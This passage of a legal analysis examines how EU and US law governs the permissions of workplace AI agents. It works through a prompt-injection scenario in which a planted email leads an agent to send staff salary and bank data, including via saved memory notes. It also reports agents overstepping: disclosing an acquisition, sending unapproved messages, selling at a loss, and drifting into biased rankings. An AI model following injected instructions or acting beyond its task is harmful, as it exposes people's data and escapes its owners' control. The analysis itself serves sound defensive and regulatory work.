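The advertising agency must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Because the list includes bank details, the agency probably has to tell the employees too. The Commission's original proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require notification only for high-risk breaches. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaching data minimisation, and €10 million or 2% for breaching Article 25 or 32. Employees can also claim compensation.

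The GDPR also covers some overreach by an agent even when no outsider is involved, such as a needless search of personnel files for a manager's private phone number.

### The Spanish guidance on agents

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* on 18 February 2026. The guidance is not itself binding, but it shows how one authority applies binding law. The AEPD considers it harder to determine who is responsible when an agent acts autonomously, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). But it treats the agent's degree of autonomy as the controller's design decision, so it would be a weak defence for the advertising agency to argue that the model chose to send the list.

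The guidance recommends a minimum safeguard called the Rule of 2, which developers first used for web browsers and later adapted to agents. An agent should never combine all three of the following without further safeguards:

- It processes material that may contain an attack.
- It can access sensitive information.
- It can act automatically.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email and concludes that an organisation should not allow a configuration with all three. The office agent also has all three, so the advertising agency has to remove one.

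| What the agency gives up | How the office agent would work |
|---|---|
| Automatic action | It reads suppliers' mail and the personnel files, but a person supervises every action that has an effect |
| Uncontrolled input | It opens personnel files and sends mail, but reads only material whose integrity and security the agency can guarantee |
| Sensitive information | It reads and answers suppliers' mail by itself, but cannot open the personnel files |

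For an agent that handles invoices, removing access to sensitive information is clearly the best choice, because the task doesn't require personnel files. Human supervision depends on how carefully people review requests before approving them, and an inbox that accepts only trusted mail is of little use to a company that needs to receive mail from its suppliers.

The rule is harder to satisfy than it looks because the AEPD counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions. Suppose the agent reads the planted message on Monday, when it cannot open the personnel files, and saves the instruction as a note. On Tuesday, the HR officer gives it access to the files for a question about pay, and it finds the note and sends the list. Each session looks safe on its own, but the note carries the instruction from one to the next. The AEPD describes separating memory by purpose, case and user,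 and warns that credentials supplied for one purpose should not be available for another.

The guidance also identifies desktop control as a permission that an administrator may overlook. An agent that can see an employee's screen and move the cursor can reach the same data as she can, so restricting the agent's own account does not keep it out of the personnel files.

The AEPD stresses that the Rule of 2 concerns cybersecurity and does not replace the GDPR's other requirements. An agent that reads only trusted mail could comply with the rule and still open more personnel files than it needs.

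### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of the software company

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to whoever makes a product, in this case the software company, not the advertising agency. From December 2027, manufacturers must protect products against unauthorised access with suitable controls, such as authentication and access management, and the products must report possible unauthorised access.

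The salary leak does not fit this wording easily, because the agent had valid access to the list and the stranger never logged in. Arguably, he gained unauthorised access through the agent, which is the confused deputy problem. Other requirements in the same annex fit better. Manufacturers must protect the confidentiality of data, limit the product's attack surface and ship it in a secure default configuration. An agent that can open every folder and write to any address as soon as it is installed would be hard to defend under these rules.

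The software company may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, however, if customers use the agent only through a website. The Act covers software products and the remote processing they need to function, but generally not standalone online services. An agent that includes a program on the employee's computer is therefore much more likely to be covered than the same agent used in a browser. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

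One duty already applies in December 2026. Since 11 September, manufacturers have had to report a vulnerability in their product within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting it. If the advertising agency tells the software company about the planted message, the company has to consider whether its agent has one. The definition of a vulnerability covers any weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems to include an agent's tendency to follow instructions in an email. But all current models have this tendency to some degree, and it is unclear whether manufacturers must report every successful attack that exploits it.

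### Access policies under NIS2 and DORA

NIS2 requires essential and important entities to have access control policies as part of managing their cybersecurity risks. These entities are mainly medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors the directive lists. The advertising agency is not covered, but a hospital with the same office agent probably would be. The directive does not specify what the policy must contain, so a hospital could have a policy and still give the agent access to the salary list. But a policy that ignored agents with access to personnel files would be hard to defend as appropriate to the risk.

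Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 sets stricter rules for certain digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres and managed service providers. Their policies must cover access by systems as well as by people, and they must assign rights according to need-to-know and least privilege. NIS2's definition of cloud services includes software that customers use online, so these rules may bind the software company if it hosts the agent and is large enough. That partly makes up for the gap in the Cyber Resilience Act, although the rules protect the software company's own systems and do not determine which folders a customer connects.

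DORA comes closest to directly limiting an agent's permissions. Financial entities must restrict access to their data and systems to what legitimate and approved functions require. If the employer were a bank, it would breach this duty by letting an agent that pays invoices open the salary list, even if nobody sent a planted message. Unlike the GDPR, DORA also protects information that is not about people, such as the bank's plans for an acquisition.

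A delegated regulation under DORA, (EU) 2024/1774, explicitly requires financial entities to apply least privilege and to be able to identify at all times which user performed an action. The second requirement is a problem for insurers whose AI agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters, a practice members of the OpenID Foundation have reported. Smaller financial entities have a simplified regime. Where DORA applies, its security rules take precedence over those of NIS2.

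### How the AI RMF can gain legal force in the United States

No federal law requires private companies in general to follow the AI RMF. The framework can still matter in court if a state gives companies credit for following it, and a contract can make it binding.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk framework. The AI RMF would count as such a framework. But the defence covers only violations of that act, such as developing AI to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Leaking a salary list does not violate the act, so the defence would not help the advertising agency.

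A different Texas law is more useful to the agency. Since September 2025, it has protected businesses with fewer than 250 employees from punitive damages after a data breach if they had a suitable cybersecurity programme. For a firm of 120 people, suitable frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that includes least privilege, but not the AI RMF. If the agency wants its limits on the agent's access to count towards this protection, it should therefore base them on NIST's security documents.

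Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies that used AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring or lending, to have a risk management programme, and let them rely on the AI RMF to show that the programme was adequate. The legislature postponed the law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one on automated decisions, which starts in January 2027. The new law doesn't require a risk management programme, and it also appears to drop the provision that let companies rely on the AI RMF. Neither law concerns file leaks by office agents.

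Federal procurement affects permissions more directly. A standard contract clause requires contractors to limit access to systems that hold federal contract information. Like the least-privilege control in SP 800-53, it covers both users and processes that act for them. If the advertising agency ran a campaign for a federal department and kept the files on the same system as its salary list, the clause would restrict what the agent could reach there. The clause would not cover the salary list if it were on a separate system. Defence contractors that handle more sensitive information must follow NIST's SP 800-171, which includes least privilege. A federal agency can also write the AI RMF into a contract, which makes it binding on that contractor.

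The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Ring, a maker of home cameras, had unfairly let every employee view customers' private videos. Excessive permissions can therefore be unfair in themselves. In 2011 the FTC settled with the payroll company Ceridian over weak security that had exposed data about its customers' employees. The salary leak resembles the Ceridian case, especially because the list includes bank details, but the FTC would still have to show substantial injury.

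The AI RMF is voluntary, but if the software company advertises that it follows the framework and has done nothing to follow it, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. The framework sets no limits on permissions, so giving an agent broad permissions does not make the claim false. A statement such as "our agent ignores instructions in incoming mail" would be much easier to disprove.

California's privacy law comes closer to the GDPR. It has covered employees' data since 2023, and it requires larger businesses to keep their use of personal information proportionate to its purpose and to take reasonable steps to secure it. An employer covered by the law would have to justify giving the agent access to the salary list, whether or not the employer followed the AI RMF.

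### The Comptroller's framework for bank examiners

US bank supervisors can influence agent permissions without new rules, because their examiners regularly inspect banks' controls. In April 2026 federal regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models, but said that generative and agentic AI "are not within the scope of this guidance", as quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. On 4 November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners that covers both.

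The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that may initiate transactions could present a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may document the following before it deploys an agent, and again after a material change:

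- what the agent is and is not designed to do
- who or what may invoke it
- which data and systems it may access
- which actions it could take
- when a person may need to review or suspend it

Including "what" may invoke the agent is important because another agent can start a task as easily as an employee can. The framework also suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the bank's attack surface, so a right to send mail is a weakness even if the agent has never used it.

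The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves actions in advance, from a human on the loop, who monitors the agent and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The choice may depend on the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action is reversible and how many actions there are. The salary leak can't be undone, which favours approval in advance.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting agents into risk tiers. Classification may depend on the possible consequences, how much agency the bank has given the agent and the degree of human oversight. In assessing a use, a bank may also consider data sensitivity and the scope of the agent's permissions. If a bank ran the advertising agency's office agent with the same permissions, nearly all of these factors would point to a high tier. Removing access to the personnel files would lower the risk without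 any change to the model.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners should tailor their work to the bank and the importance of the use, and should not treat super intelligence as a separate category of risk. Banks must still operate safely and soundly and obey existing law, including security guidelines that require them to consider access controls for customer information. Customer information does not include a list of a bank's own employees' salaries.

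The framework's indirect influence may also be limited. In August, federal regulators adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. An examiner may therefore have little basis for formally criticizing a bank that has no record of its agent's permissions. Large banks have more reason for caution. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* explains that the OCC may take enforcement action against them over practices it would tolerate in a community bank.

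State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September the state regulators' umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

### A wrong payment that none of these laws prevents

Suppose the advertising agency refuses to pay a printing company €18,000 because the posters arrived in the wrong colours. Someone asks the office agent to pay the overdue invoices, and it pays this one too. The supplier and its account are genuine, the agent has permission to make the payment, and nobody planted an instruction to trick it.

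The GDPR does not help because the harm does not involve personal data. NIS2 and DORA do not cover an advertising agency. Even a bank could argue that it complied with DORA's access rule, since paying invoices is an approved function. In the United States, the FTC's power protects consumers, and the OCC supervises banks. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, compensates only natural persons. The agency can try to recover the money from the printer, but none of these laws required the agency or the software company to limit what the agent could pay.

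Nannini and colleagues argue that the Cyber Resilience Act covers security but not harm from an agent's normal operation. The disputed invoice supports their argument, because the Act has no requirement about whether a properly authorised payment was wise.

Their claim holds where an agent merely spends its owner's money badly, but it is a little too broad for other kinds of harm. The Act can apply to some normal operation where an agent reads too much or damages systems. It requires products to process only the data, "personal or other", that their intended purpose needs. If an agent is designed so that it reads every personnel file whenever it pays an invoice, the software company may breach this requirement without any attack. EU law also defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage or disrupt information systems or harm their users, so a threat does not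 require an attacker. An agent deleting a mail archive while tidying up could therefore be one of the risks that the manufacturer has to assess.

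## Whether the rules cover general-purpose agents with broad permissions

Suppose a software company sells an agent for any office task. An employer lets it open every mailbox and shared folder, send mail and make payments, but never uses it for recruitment or anything else on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Does the AI Act or the AI RMF call for anyone to limit those permissions?

The AI RMF covers this agent because it covers every AI system, but it is voluntary and leaves the employer to set the limits. The disagreement is about the AI Act.

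### The argument that the AI Act already covers agents

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent is an AI system.
2. The Act's duties depend on how people use a system, whatever technology is inside it.
3. A technology-neutral law does not need a new category each time the technology changes.
4. The Act therefore already regulates agents, including this one.

Several sources partly support the view that the rules cover general-purpose agents. Steptoe's *AI agents navigating emerging risks and compliance challenges under EU law* describes agents as "already subject to extensive regulation under EU law", counting data protection and cybersecurity law as well as the AI Act. The European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". Nannini and colleagues say that the legislature deliberately did not define agents, because a definition based on what a system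 does can outlast any particular design.

The office agent is an AI system, and duties do depend on use, but "use" in the AI Act mostly means the purpose for which the provider supplies the system. Nannini and colleagues say that an agent's regulatory profile depends on its field, the type of external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. This is a good description of EU law as a whole, but the type of action matters much less under the AI Act alone. An agent that only drafts payment orders and one that carries them out have the same status under the Act if both are sold for bookkeeping.

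Technology neutrality is a good reason not to write a special law for agents, but a rule on permissions can be neutral too. The EU's financial-sector law DORA restricts access to what approved functions require. It doesn't mention agents, but it still applies to a bank's agent. A similar sentence in the AI Act would cover the office agent without a new category.

The agent is therefore within the Act's scope, but this alone does not require the employer to limit the agent's permissions. The employer must support its staff's AI literacy, avoid prohibited practices and observe any transparency duties. It can meet these duties and still give the agent unrestricted access to the company's bank account.

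### How the sales material can change the answer

An agent sold for any office task may be classified as high-risk even if the employer using it never puts it to a high-risk use. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a provider that presents a system as broadly applicable has to exclude high-risk uses consistently. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the requirement may be hard for providers to meet. Many providers advertise their products for human resources, legal research or public-sector decisions, all of which overlap with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

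If the final guidelines keep this rule, it could extend the Act's security requirements to many ordinary office agents from December 2027. An employer that used such an agent only for invoices would still be using a high-risk system, and the provider would have to make it resilient to prompt injection.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court, however. The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, and a brochure that never mentions recruitment arguably does not specify that use. The draft also seems inconsistent. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026) notes that reasonably foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. Yet the European Commission would include high-risk uses in that purpose, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. The best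 way to reconcile the two is probably to treat a use as misuse only if it goes against the provider's description, in which case few uses would count as misuse when the description is broad enough to include everything.

A provider can also avoid the rule by clearly excluding high-risk uses in all its material. It might lose some customers, but it does not have to remove any of the agent's permissions.

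The draft gives some weight to what a system can do, so a vendor that leaves out any connection to recruitment software has a better case than one that only adds a disclaimer. But this concerns the product as sold, and the employer usually grants the permissions later.

The hardest version of the question is therefore about an agent whose provider has excluded every high-risk use.

### The critics' argument about fit

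*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which first appeared in March, is the most detailed criticism of how the Act treats agents. It accepts that the Act applies to agents but argues that the Act fits them badly, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each risk belongs to an identifiable party. But an agent's risks depend on its tools and permissions, which can change every week.

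In one experiment, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending business. It found suppliers and managed stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Setting prices and ordering goods were part of the agent's job, so a permission check would not have stopped it. A spending limit would have reduced the loss.

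Gardhouse and colleagues focus on agents that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk, the combination subject to the most rules. Most of the weaknesses they describe are therefore in the Act's strictest requirements, which do not apply to an office agent outside the high-risk category.

#### Permissions and the deployer

Their most important point for access control is that deployers choose an agent's tools, permissions and environment but have only light duties. Of these duties, they count only monitoring and keeping logs as concerning performance. When an agent gains new abilities, they write, "heightened risks are not met with heightened regulatory obligations".

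The criticism slightly understates what the Act requires for high-risk agents, because their deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, which can limit permissions. But it is right about the office agent. The employer can give the agent access to the payment system and later to the personnel files without taking on any new duty under the AI Act, as long as the agent's purpose stays the same.

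The paper also argues that providers must design oversight measures and explain them to deployers, but that the Act does not clearly require deployers to put complex measures into practice. The reply is stronger here, because Article 26(1) makes the provider's instructions binding and Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for implementing the provider's oversight measures. Article 26(3) would make little sense if implementation were optional.

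Some deployers must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it, which would be a natural time to review the system's access. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. A private company that uses a recruitment agent is generally exempt. The Commission has drafted a template for these assessments and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to Uuk.

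#### Performance, hijacking and context

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which assumes that somebody can tell a correct result from an incorrect one. Gardhouse and colleagues give an example where this is difficult, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. An agent told to "sort out the overdue invoices" presents the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because it has to decide which suppliers can wait.

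They consider robustness a better concept for agents, but object that the Act reduces it largely to backups and fail-safes. However, the Act only says that robustness "may" be achieved this way, and it also requires resilience to errors that arise from interaction with people and other systems. So a provider could hardly ignore the risk that a customer talks the agent into a discount, even if no component fails.

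The risk management duty in Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The paper argues that this leaves out harm from behaviour nobody anticipated. This objection is weaker for permissions, because a provider that caps payments at 500 euros doesn't have to predict why the agent might try to pay 5,000.

Gardhouse and Oueslati argue in their shorter article that the attacks listed in Article 15 do not reflect prompt injection. This is one of their weaker claims, since the list includes inputs designed to make the model err. The longer paper argues more convincingly that the list concentrates on tampering with data, models or inputs, whereas an attacker can also hijack an agent by leading it through a series of actions that each look harmless.

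For an administrator, the most useful part of the critique may be its account of privacy. An assistant booking a medical appointment may need to give the clinic its user's medical history, but it should not send her bank details. It may legitimately have access to both because it also pays her bills. Whether disclosure is appropriate depends on the task, and a folder permission cannot express that. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a startup's agent that, in 2025, revealed a possible company acquisition to an outsider and then sent an apology nobody had approved.

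The AI Act's data governance rules do little about this because they cover the data used to train, validate and test a system. Tokens limited to a single task would help in both cases, if someone can determine what the task requires.

#### Suppliers and supervisors

An agent's tools often come from companies other than the providers of the model or the system. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the most difficult form of the "many-hands problem", in which no single party knows enough to manage the whole risk. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers, and the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. The Act does not require such an agreement from the maker of a payment tool for an office agent that is not high-risk.

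Their proposals include having one central body collect information from across the supply chain and monitoring agents continuously after release. They also suggest regulating the tools, permissions and interfaces around an agent, partly through existing contract, tort and financial law. They are less convinced by the approach of California and New York, whose frontier AI laws place duties on large developers. That approach would not address an employer that gives a small company's agent access to everything.

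Supervision would need more staff in any case. The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees across all its tasks in late 2025. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models, had about 30 working almost entirely on agentic risks from the most advanced models. The comparison is less relevant to office agents, because national authorities are responsible for most of them, but few of those authorities are likely to have more expertise on agents than the AI Office.

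### The Future Society's doubt about the standards

In June 2025, The Future Society, a non-profit where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, published *Ahead of the Curve*, a report on agents by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet. The report and the March 2026 critique share an author, so they should not count as two independent assessments.

In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk given shortly before publication, Staes-Polet is fairly positive about the Act. He says the rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems can both apply to an agent, and that model providers, system providers and deployers each have a part in managing its risks. But he calls it "an open question" whether agents qualify as high-risk.

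In the division of work he describes, model providers do the most because they have the most expertise and resources. They map broad risks, system providers develop more specific scenarios, and deployers do something closer to filling in a form. This division is reasonable for a danger such as help with cyberattacks, which starts with the model. It is less suitable for permissions, because the model provider does not know which folders an employer will connect. A form could help if it asked the employer to justify each permission, but the AI Act does not require such a form for the office agent.

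The report was more pessimistic about technical standards, concluding that they "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, are more hopeful because the European standards organisations have publicly recognised that agents present distinct problems. But they also report that recent classifications of attacks on agents, including one by the security organisation OWASP, came too late for the drafting of the cybersecurity standard and were not reflected in its working documents.

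The evidence so far supports The Future Society's doubt, because the May 2026 draft of that standard has no heading on agents, tools or permissions. A better standard would still leave most of the problem unsolved, because providers of ordinary office agents can comply with the AI Act without it.

### Whether new rules would be premature

The European policy committee of the computing association ACM also found existing EU rules insufficient for agents and recommended continuous, dynamic oversight, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). The committee still considers the AI Act a strong foundation.

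The European Commission comes closest to defending a policy of waiting, saying that the AI Office will consider strategies for the risks of agents "if need be". There is a reasonable case for waiting, because a law that prescribed a particular kind of token or approval screen could be out of date before it applied, and companies still lack standards that explain the existing rules.

But this is mainly an argument against detailed technical rules. Legislators can require that an agent's access match its task without knowing how agents will work in 2030. They would still have to decide which companies the rule should cover.

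A stronger objection to a new rule is that it would partly duplicate the GDPR and DORA. The protection it added would mostly be for an ordinary company's money and confidential business information. Companies already have their own reasons to protect those, so a legislator could sensibly leave the choice to them. This argument is weaker when an agent can damage someone else's systems or send out a customer's secrets.

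### When a new tool makes the use high-risk

Suppose the office agent assigns each customer query to whichever of six employees has the fewest open queries. Annex III covers task allocation only if it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits, so this use is not high-risk.

A team leader then connects the agent to the customer feedback tool so it can include comments in a monthly report. The tool also contains a rating for each employee. The agent finds the ratings and starts giving difficult queries to the highest-rated employees. It now allocates tasks according to individual behaviour, which is a high-risk use under point 4(b). The daily instruction is still "share out today's queries", and nobody notices the change.

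Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider if it modifies the agent's intended purpose so that the agent becomes high-risk, but here nobody decided to change that purpose. If a modification requires a decision, the agent is still not high-risk, and the six employees lack the Act's protection against this kind of use. If a change in actual use is enough, the employer became a provider without knowing it and has already missed a conformity assessment.

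Actual use is probably the better test, since the employment category exists to protect workers, and an employer should not escape its duties by failing to check how its agent is used. Authorities can consider the employer's ignorance when they set a fine, because under Article 99 they must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. But the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specified, so it is uncertain whether actual use is the test. The Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 may resolve this.

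If the feedback tool is itself an AI system that rates employees, the draft's rule on combined systems might clarify the legal status, but it would not alert the team leader.

Even specialists find classification difficult. In a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative, cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final Act and the draft guidelines, so the share may be lower now. A team leader who only wants customer comments in a report is still unlikely to think about Annex III.

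The employer could prevent the problem by requiring approval for every new tool and having the approver check what the tool records about people. It could also give the agent access to the comments but not the ratings. The AI Act requires neither measure while the agent is outside the high-risk category. The AI RMF recommends documenting a system's scope and keeping an inventory, which would at least give the employer a description to compare with the agent's new behaviour.

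### When an agent's behaviour changes over time

The recruitment agent is high-risk from the start, but its behaviour can change after it is sold even if its model, software and permissions stay the same. Suppose it keeps notes on which candidates the HR officer moves up its list. After six months, the notes include "prefers applicants without career gaps", and the agent ranks people accordingly. It has also begun to search for applicants online before scoring their CVs.

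Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change, made after a system has gone on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 makes an exception for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.

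| Change in the recruitment agent | Did the provider plan for it? | Does it affect compliance or purpose? | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It remembers that the HR officer wants short summaries | Yes | No | No |
| It marks down career gaps because of its notes | It planned the memory, but not this effect | Yes, since this may discriminate against parents | Probably |
| It looks up applicants online before scoring them | It supplied both tools, but did not assess them together | Probably, since the ranking now depends on untested data | Probably |

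The provider would gain little by arguing that the career-gap rule is a defect in the original design rather than a change to the system, because a defective high-risk system also breaches the Act. But the distinction matters if the employer caused the change, for example by switching on a memory function that the provider had told it to leave off, because the employer might then become the provider.

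A provider can assess limits that apply to every sequence of actions, but it cannot assess each sequence in advance because there are too many. An agent with ten tools can make five calls in 100,000 sequences, and an eleventh tool raises this to 161,051. As limits, the provider might let the agent remember formatting preferences but not opinions about applicants, and block web searches during scoring. Narrow permissions therefore make it easier to show that later behaviour stays within what the provider assessed.

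Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. This conclusion is well grounded, because a provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed cannot tell whether the original assessment still holds. The provider would also struggle to show that the agent performs consistently throughout its life, as Article 15 requires, or that its logs can reveal a substantial modification, as Article 12 requires.

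The number of agents this conclusion affects depends on what "untraceable" means. If providers had to fully explain why an agent produced a particular ranking, no recruitment agent based on a language model could comply, because nobody can do that. A more practical test would treat drift as traceable if the provider can detect a change in the agent's behaviour and connect it to a new model version, tool or memory entry. For example, the provider could have the agent rank the same 200 fictional applications every week and keep dated copies of the agent's memory. If applicants with career gaps fell from an average position of 90 to 140, the provider would know the agent had changed and could look for the memory entry responsible.

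The Digital Omnibus also postponed the requirements behind this conclusion. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, when the rules for Annex III systems were due to start that August. They described the essential requirements as "already binding" for systems placed on the market after the applicable dates. Those dates are now in December 2027 and August 2028, so no agent breaches these requirements in December 2026, however much it drifts. Until the rules start, the conclusion is a warning to providers about what they have to build.

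Some agents whose behaviour drifts may escape the requirements for longer, because Article 111 generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the definition of a substantial modification depends on an initial conformity assessment, which an older agent may never have had. Its provider might also argue that notes in the agent's memory changed its behaviour but not its design. If authorities accept that argument, a recruitment agent sold in November 2027 could change considerably through its memory and remain outside the high-risk rules, while a competitor that deliberately redesigned its agent would have to comply.

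For an ordinary office agent, drift matters under the high-risk rules only if it leads to a high-risk use, as it did with the employee ratings.

### Proposals for agent-specific rules and guidance

Most proposals in 2026 would add guidance to the AI Act without amending it. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the harmonised standards to address agents explicitly and prioritise three questions: how people can oversee autonomous agents, how to manage data that agents collect continuously, and how to apply accuracy, consistency and robustness to open-ended tasks. They also want the AI Office to tell makers of models with systemic risk how to assess foreseeable use in agents, reduce the risk of losing control, and deal with harm that arises only when agents interact. None of these priorities specifically concerns the permissions an agent should have.

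A European Commission call for tenders for technical assistance includes a section on testing the safety and security of agents. Uuk reports that on 16 November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together commercial and non-commercial interests, discussed two possible subjects for its advice, agents and AI companions.

Nugteren, writing outside the EU institutions, notes in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the Code of Practice for model makers already lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies to evaluate. The brief also cites two 2026 guidance documents on agents, a governance framework from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley. In the United States, NIST still plans a control overlay for agents. It could be the most specific of these documents on permissions,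 but it would remain voluntary for private companies.

The European Commission could also add uses to Annex III without a new law. It says it reviews the list every year and can amend it by delegated act, subject to the conditions in Article 7. These require, among other things, that a new use belong to one of the eight existing areas. The Commission could probably add another use in managing employees, but paying a company's invoices does not fit any of the areas. Parliament and the Council would have to change the Act to make an agent high-risk because of its broad permissions alone.

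### The three access failures under each instrument

In the table below, "required" means that the provider must address the failure but can usually choose how. It does not mean that the law requires least privilege. The requirements for high-risk agents do not apply yet. The column for other agents covers only the AI Act, not other laws such as the GDPR. The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, but it does not recommend any particular measure against these failures. The last column covers the AI RMF and its generative AI profile, but not NIST's separate security guidance, which gives more specific advice, including least privilege.

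| Access failure | AI Act: high-risk agent | AI Act: other agents | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | **Required**, on the better reading of Article 15(5) | **Not addressed** | **Recommended** in general terms, as part of evaluating security (Measure 2.7) |
| Prompt injection | **Required** by Article 15(5) | **Not addressed** | **Recommended**: evaluate security (Measure 2.7) and test with injection attacks (generative AI profile) |
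| Overreach without an attacker | **Required** in part: risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) and errors (Article 15(4)); purely financial harm is mostly **not addressed** | **Not addressed** | **Recommended**: define the scope (Map 3.3), monitor behaviour (Measure 2.4) and be able to stop the system (Manage 2.4) |
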